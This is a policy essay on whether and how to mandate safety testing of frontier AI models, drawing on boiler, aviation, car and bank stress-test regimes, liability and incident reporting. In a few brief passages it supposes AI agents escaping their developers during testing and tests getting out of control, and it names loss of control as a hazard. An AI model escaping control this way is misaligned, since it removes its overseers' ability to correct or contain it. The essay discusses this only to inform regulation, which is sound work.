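Defenders of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, worry that an approval system might hold these models to a stricter standard or keep them off the market, because a developer can withdraw a chatbot or change its filters but can't recall weights from thousands of computers. They argue that this would concentrate power in a few large companies and make it harder for outside researchers to examine models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that regulators should consider the risk an open model adds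 to what people can already do with the internet and other tools, and found the existing evidence of added risk weak. In 2024, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended that the government monitor open models but not yet restrict them.

That evidence came from much less capable models. That open models cannot be recalled is also a reason to test them more carefully before release, because a 45-day suspension does little once people have copied the weights. The defenders' concern about cost is easier to address, because the July FRONTIER Act reserved its strictest duties for companies with billions of dollars in revenue and spending. A university or small company that published a model would not have needed a verifier.

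### Who should do the testing

CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until the administration renamed it in 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Under most of the proposals, the Commerce Department would also decide whether to block a model. It also promotes American exports, and the president can fire the Secretary at will. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would also have appointed the official who licensed verifiers. An administration could pressure CAISI to pass a favoured company's model or delay a critic's, and without published criteria outsiders would find it hard to tell.

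Federal testing also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to test models before release would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. With too few testers, the government must either delay models it has not examined or allow their release. The institute adds that because there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch.

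Supporters of private verifiers doubt that the government can do the testing. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says this is because "the tests don't exist yet". The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) expects competition between verifiers to produce them, because no developer wants a slow, incompetent or expensive verifier and the Commerce Department could revoke a biased one's licence. But developers might also prefer a lenient verifier, and the department would find leniency hard to prove without its own test for comparison. FAI itself wants CAISI to keep a strong ability to measure models.

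Private evaluators also face questions about their independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put much of its money and effort into AI risk. Ties to AI companies are another concern. The July FRONTIER Act would have required the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, to report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

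A published standard would make the choice of tester less important, because a second tester could check the first one's result. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes official hazard levels for AI, like those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with required safeguards at each level. NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies would publish the levels within six months. That schedule looks optimistic, because European standards bodies missed a two-year deadline for their AI standards. However, covering three well-described hazards (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control) is a smaller task than covering the EU's entire high-risk list.

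## How the cases compare, and the arguments for and against a mandate

Boilers, buildings, aircraft and cars must meet thresholds set by someone other than the maker, whereas the main AI laws let developers set their own. The table also includes stress tests for large American banks, because regulators use the results to calculate a required safety margin.

| Case | What is measured | Who sets the threshold | Who tests | What happens on failure | Experience of failure before the rule |
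|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Stress in the metal; pressure in a water test | Congress in 1852; later ASME committees, once a state adopts their code | The maker and inspectors | Nobody may use the boiler | Decades of explosions and thousands of deaths |
| Buildings | Calculated strength against expected loads | Code committees, then states and cities | The engineer calculates; the city reviews | No permit, or no permission to move in | A long record of collapses, plus data on loads and materials |
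| Aircraft structures | Strength at 1.5 times the limit load | The FAA | The manufacturer, under FAA oversight | No type certificate until the manufacturer fixes the problem | About 30 years of powered flight |
| Car roofs | Force the roof resists, as a multiple of the car's weight | NHTSA | The manufacturer; NHTSA checks some cars | Recall and fines | More than 10,000 rollover deaths a year |
| Large US banks | Capital lost in a simulated recession | The Federal Reserve | The Federal Reserve, with the banks' data | The bank must hold more capital | Many banking crises, most recently in 2008 |
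| Frontier models in the EU | Dangerous capabilities and strength of safeguards | The developer; the AI Office can object | The developer and outside evaluators | More safeguards or no release; possible fines | No large disaster |
| Frontier models under state laws | Whether the developer keeps its published promises | The developer | The developer; in Illinois, also an auditor from 2028 | Fines | No large disaster |
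| Frontier models in US federal practice | Unpublished | The government | The government, if the company gives it access | Delay or forced withdrawal | Two months of concern about one model's cyberattack abilities |

The older rules and the AI laws differ more in who sets the threshold than in whether testing is independent, because makers do much of the testing in every engineering field.

The older thresholds also followed a long record of failures, from which engineers learned what to test. The water test puts a boiler under the kind of load that bursts boilers, and the plate in the roof test imitates a rollover. Engineers in all of these fields chose a number without waiting for an exact theory. The Army Air Corps settled on 1.5 partly because aeroplanes with about that margin were already flying safely. If the number had been too low, later experience could have shown it.

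Legislatures can get similar experience without waiting for an AI disaster. The Franklin Institute learned why boilers burst by blowing them up in a quarry, and AI developers can provoke failures in a laboratory far more cheaply. But burst boilers had already killed thousands of people, so nobody doubted that a failure in the quarry represented a real danger. AI researchers still have to find out which failures in the laboratory lead to harm outside it.

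### Bank stress tests

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have invested or left in the business. Losses use up this money before they reach depositors, so capital works like spare strength in a beam. Regulators measure capital as a percentage of the bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily.

The Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and other regulators first stress-tested the largest banks in 2009, during the financial crisis. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, writes that ten of the 19 banks had to raise a total of $75 billion, and that nine of the ten raised their share from private sources within six months. Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who worked at the Treasury in 2009, credits the tests with part of the later rise in large banks' capital, from about 5 percent to 12 percent or more.

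Each year, the Federal Reserve now simulates a severe recession in which unemployment reaches at least 10 percent and house and share prices fall. It estimates how far each bank's capital ratio would drop and uses the result to set a stress capital buffer, which the bank must hold on top of a fixed minimum. Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the formula:

buffer = the larger of (projected fall in the capital ratio + four quarters of dividends) and 2.5 percent

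Suppose a bank's ratio falls from 12 to 9.6 percent in the simulation, and a year of dividends equals another 0.5 points. Its buffer is the 2.4-point fall plus the dividends, or 2.9 percent. If another bank's ratio falls by 1 point and it pays the same dividends, the sum is 1.5 percent, so its buffer is the 2.5 percent floor.

In December 2024, banking associations sued for more information about the models behind these estimates and a chance to comment on them. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, agreed with much of their complaint. She criticised the programme's "limited transparency", large swings from year to year and lack of a meaningful appeals process (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Governor Waller (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, argued that disclosure would build confidence in the fairness of the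 process and improve the models. The fairness argument is serious because a small change in a model can cost a bank billions of dollars.

Barr compares full disclosure to handing out the exam questions in advance. In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. These contracts reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, and they were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. Renewing them in a real downturn would have become prohibitively expensive. Barr (2025) adds in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that banks will object to model features that raise their requirements and keep quiet about features that understate their risks, so public comment may gradually weaken the test.

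The banks got most of what they wanted. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised the changes, with only Barr voting against them. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board will ask for comments on its scenarios and models every year and, from 2028, average each bank's results over two years. The Chinese news article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍) reports that the Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level. The board has frozen the existing buffers until 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). It is too early to tell whether Barr's fears about gaming will come true.

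An AI regulator could partly avoid this conflict by publishing the procedure, scoring method and pass mark but using new prompts for each model. If a model failed, the regulator could show the developer the prompts, hear an appeal and never use those prompts again.

### The argument for a mandate

Supporters of a mandate usually argue that developers do not bear all the losses when their systems fail, that competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, that outsiders cannot judge whether a system is safe, and that required tests have worked in other fields.

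The premise about costs is strongest for rare, very large harms. Suppose an AI-assisted attack would cause $100 billion in damage, but the developer could pay only $20 billion. A $500 million safeguard would lower the chance of the attack by one percentage point. It would save society an expected $1 billion but the developer only $200 million, so a developer that considered only its own money would not install it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

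The premise is much weaker for ordinary failures, because a chatbot that gives wrong answers loses customers. The break-in at Hugging Face falls somewhere in between. Hugging Face suffered the attack, but OpenAI also paused its own model training, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

There is good evidence that competition puts cautious AI companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed it to pausing development under certain conditions (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*), but the company dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive said this was partly because unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". In July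 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to pace AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also called in writing for regulation (Axios, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*).

Companies also have a reason to exaggerate the pressure, since it excuses their own choices. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), New York legislator Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require. Anthropic's dropped pledge is stronger evidence of the pressure than the public statements are, because the company had built much of its reputation on such commitments.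 If the companies are right, a mandate would have to bind all the serious competitors to help.

Customers and regulators both have difficulty judging whether AI models are safe. Customers who can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one won't pay extra for safety. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues describe in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* how regulators lack in-house experts and access to company records. For example, Anthropic's chief executive has warned publicly about biological weapons, but the company did not publish the internal studies behind the warning. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, had a budget of $10 million, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

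The premise is too broad, however, because Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute can measure how easily attackers get past a released model's safeguards. Outsiders know much less about unreleased models, internal use and how companies run their own tests. This is a good reason to require access and disclosure, but it doesn't by itself justify a numerical safety margin, because a regulator that can't judge a model's safety will also struggle to choose the number.

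Required tests in other fields have a mostly favourable record. After 1852, boiler explosions fell faster than the earlier trend, and later research did not support Peltzman's claim that drivers cancelled out the whole benefit of car standards. But governments usually introduced tests together with inspections, licensing or better accident investigations, so it is hard to say how much the tests contributed.

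Medical devices are a counterexample. In *Regulating the Innovators* (2022), the economist Parker Rogers studied types of devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had moved into less strictly regulated classes. Deaths and serious injuries from defective devices did not measurably increase. For some types they fell, possibly because companies took more care once injured patients could sue them more easily. The result shows that a safety test can stop being useful, but not that approval is useless for new and dangerous devices, because the FDA presumably chose devices that it already considered fairly safe.

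### Measuring the risk

Opponents object that AI has no agreed equivalent of load or strength. Stanovsky and colleagues' criticism of benchmarks is one version of this objection. The OECD post *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management* raises another, even though its author wants strict rules. Under ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in cars, engineers rate each possible failure by how badly it could hurt people, how likely it is to lead to an accident and how easily the driver could prevent one. Brakes therefore need much stronger safeguards against failure than a warning light does. The post argues that nobody can rate a language model's failures this way, because the model's abilities are not fully known and engineers can't divide it into parts with separate functions.

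This is a good argument against giving a general-purpose model a single safety rating, but it is less persuasive against rating one hazard at a time. The car ratings themselves use a few broad categories, and a regulator could rate help with nerve agents as more serious than help with shoplifting without knowing everything else the model can do.

The OECD post also proposes a rule for cases in which risks can't be measured. Biologists work with dangerous microbes at one of four safety levels, and the post suggests treating AI with unknown risks like an unknown virus, which it says automatically goes to the strictest laboratories. Practice is more flexible, and in 2020 many laboratories grew the new coronavirus at the second-strictest level. Still, a law can reasonably require precautions before anyone has measured the danger precisely. It is harder to decide what evidence would justify relaxing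 them, but without a rule for doing so, a temporary precaution could become a permanent ban.

### Outdated rules and false confidence

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee American home loans, had to pass a stress test long before the large banks did. Frame, Gerardi and Willen explain why the test failed in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*. The regulator spent almost a decade developing the test, which took effect in 2002. It estimated default risk from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated the model, although lenders had become much less careful. Both companies passed comfortably in all 24 quarters the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government took them over as insolvent, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

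Defaults during the crisis were four to five times as high as the model predicted. Frame and colleagues reran the test with current data and added information such as borrowers' credit scores. This version would have revealed the shortage of capital a year earlier. The official scenario also assumed that house prices would fall by 11 percent, but they fell by 18 percent. With actual house prices and the updated model, the test would have revealed the shortage by the end of 2006.

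The regulator had difficulty updating the test because the law required it to publish every detail of the model, which made any substantial change slow and cumbersome. Barr fears the same problem for today's bank tests. AI changes faster than mortgages, so a number written into a statute could be obsolete before the first company has to meet it. A legislature could instead write the duty into the statute and have an agency review the numbers every year. The legislature could also make each number expire unless the agency renews it, though an understaffed agency might then leave no limit in force.

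The same case supports the objection about false confidence. According to Frame and colleagues, when the test began, well-known economists thought a company able to pass it had an "effectively zero" chance of going bust. Barr expects predictable tests to make banks reduce the extra capital they hold voluntarily and invest less in managing their own risks. If banks all rely on the official models, they may also make the same mistakes.

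A test can mislead even if nobody games it. In the Federal Reserve's simulations, the average projected fall in banks' capital ratios shrank from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026. The Levy Economics Institute attributes this mainly to higher projected income, helped by high interest rates. The test largely omits the bond losses that high rates cause, and its scenario assumes that rates will fall in a recession.

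The harm from false confidence depends on what people would believe without the test. AI companies already publish their own evaluations, and a required test could expose weaknesses that those evaluations miss. Lawmakers can also prevent developers from using a passed test as a complete defence against liability. Under the US car safety statute, complying with a federal standard doesn't exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability, although the *Geier* decision limits some lawsuits. A similar clause for AI would give developers a reason to look for dangers outside the official test.

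### Costs and innovation

People who warn that safety rules can be expensive usually cite nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added requirements for plants that utilities were already building. Redesigning a half-built plant is expensive, and every month of delay adds interest on the loans. Two reactors that entered service in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

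Safety rules explain only part of this increase. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the American cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors, such as supervising workers. Regulation may have caused some of those costs, but poor management and low productivity also contributed. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares 349 reactors in seven countries and reports much smaller increases in many other countries, and falling costs in some periods. Strict safety rules therefore don't always make a technology unaffordable.

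The clearest lesson for AI is that a regulator should settle a test before a developer spends months training a model, and should rarely change it for projects already under way. But the regulator also needs to update the test quickly. It could apply most new requirements only to models whose training has not yet started, with an exception for urgent dangers.

Nuclear power also shows that too much caution can lead to deaths. In a 2013 study, Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. If regulation stopped utilities from building more reactors, it probably caused some deaths. An AI regulator would face a similar tradeoff if a test delayed a model that could speed up medical research.

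Medical devices give a more direct measure of how approval affects innovation. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern found that the first device of a new kind took 34 percent (7.2 months) longer to get through FDA approval than later ones. She estimated that such a delay adds at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. The novelty of the technology made little difference to the delay, but approval became much faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines. Clear tests may therefore burden innovators less than vague duties that an official interprets case by case. But Rogers found that companies developed more and better devices after the FDA relaxed its rules, and the increase was especially strong among small and inexperienced firms.

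*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that documentation and outside checks have helped aviation innovate by making liability more predictable. This is plausible, but every country with a large aircraft industry regulates it, so there is no unregulated one for comparison.

### Large firms and foreign competitors

Testing and paperwork can cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that setting up the quality management system needed for high-risk AI would cost €193,000 to €330,000. The upper figure is a third of yearly revenue for a company that takes in €1 million, but less than 0.1 percent for one that takes in €500 million. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers became 17 percent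 more concentrated, according to *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg.

Lawmakers can exempt small firms, as California does by reserving its main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. But size thresholds can discourage innovation. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, examined French labour rules that apply to firms with at least 50 employees. It found that firms just below the limit innovated less when their market grew, and estimated that the rules reduced innovation in France by more than 5 percent. A $500 million threshold affects far fewer firms, but it leaves out a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. A test for one severe hazard might therefore need to cover small developers too, with public funding.

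A mandate could push some developers abroad, but research on other industries suggests that the effect is usually small. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, found modest losses of trade and jobs, mainly in industries that pollute heavily, and concluded that other factors mattered more to where companies locate. An AI company can rent computers abroad more easily than a steelmaker can move a mill, but moving doesn't help much if the law covers every model on sale in the country, as the EU's AI Act does.

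A company may keep a product out of the regulated market. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation. A national law also can't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights that anyone can download. If a downloadable foreign model gives the same help with a weapon, delaying a domestic one prevents little harm. This objection is much weaker if the domestic model is substantially more capable, or if the danger is that the developer's own agents will escape during testing.

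### Liability and insurance

Courts can punish carelessness even when no law prescribes a test. Kierans and colleagues point to a 1932 American case in which a tugboat owner was liable for failing to carry a working radio, although most tugs did not have one. The court compared the low cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. An AI developer could likewise be negligent even if it tested at least as much as its competitors. A court might also treat a voluntary guide, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do.

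Nuclear law goes further. Kierans and colleagues explain that a plant's operator remains liable for harm that outsiders cause if the operator failed to take adequate security measures. A comparable rule would make an AI developer pay if criminals stole poorly protected weights and used them in an attack. The EU considered a directive on AI liability but abandoned it in early 2025.

Liability works less well as damage grows. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the American nuclear industry must pay for an accident, and the combined insurance pool is now about $16 billion. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, or well over $100 billion. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a developer causes a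 small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. The developer would then pay before it caused more damage than it could cover, but a jury would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been.

Compulsory insurance would give an outside company a financial stake in the safety of AI systems, as boiler insurance did for boilers. Boiler insurers could calculate premiums from hundreds of explosions a year, but AI insurers have almost no record of severe losses. Some are limiting their exposure instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance could work sooner for frequent, moderate losses, such as computer break-ins by AI agents, than for an epidemic that AI helped cause.

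### Incident reporting

Reports made after an AI system's release can reveal dangers that no tester thought to look for. Gailmard and colleagues argue that many risks of AI become visible only in use, and that regulators need a systematic record of them before they can write precise rules. They recommend requiring developers to report a narrow set of severe events and letting anyone report less serious ones. A broader requirement could overwhelm the regulator with poor reports or encourage companies to comply only superficially.

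NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System shows how to encourage candour. Pilots and other aviation workers report mistakes and near misses in confidence, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within ten days. NASA has no power to punish them, and it removes names before it shares the reports. Employees of AI developers could use a similar channel to report a test that nearly got out of control. This would partly fill a gap that GovAI found in California's law, which covers few incidents that cause no actual harm.

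Reporting systems miss many incidents, even in fields that have used them for decades. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that doctors and others typically failed to report about 94 percent of harmful drug reactions. A regulator therefore can't treat a small number of reports as proof of safety. Reporting also comes too late for the first victims of a catastrophe, so it can supplement testing before release but can't replace it. Its main value for a mandate would be to show which laboratory failures also happen in real use.

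### Licensing software engineers

A structural engineer who seals a set of drawings takes personal responsibility for them, but most programmers have no equivalent duty. In *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, Warden notes that California began licensing civil engineers after the St Francis Dam collapsed in 1928 and killed around 400 people. He wants more accountability for software too, but he considers compulsory licences for all programmers unworkable. The United States has about two million software engineers, compared with 200,000 civil engineers. Many software engineers are self-taught, they change their products constantly, and executives can overrule them or hire someone else.

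Warden proposes voluntary accreditation and a single owner for each project, who could veto unsafe decisions and put objections on record. Voluntary licensing has a discouraging history. An American licensing exam for software engineers began in 2013, but only 81 people took it in five sittings, and the national council that ran it ended it in 2019. Few employers asked for the licence, so engineers had little reason to get it.

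A narrower requirement would suit frontier AI better. Since only a few companies build these models, a law could require each to name a senior safety officer who signs the evidence before every release and is personally liable for knowingly false statements. American chief executives and finance chiefs have had a similar duty for company accounts since 2002. The officer could confirm that the company had run the tests it described and reported the bad results, but couldn't guarantee that a model was safe, because a model can't be checked the way an engineer checks a beam. The law would also have to protect an officer who refused to sign, because otherwise the company could appoint a more compliant one.
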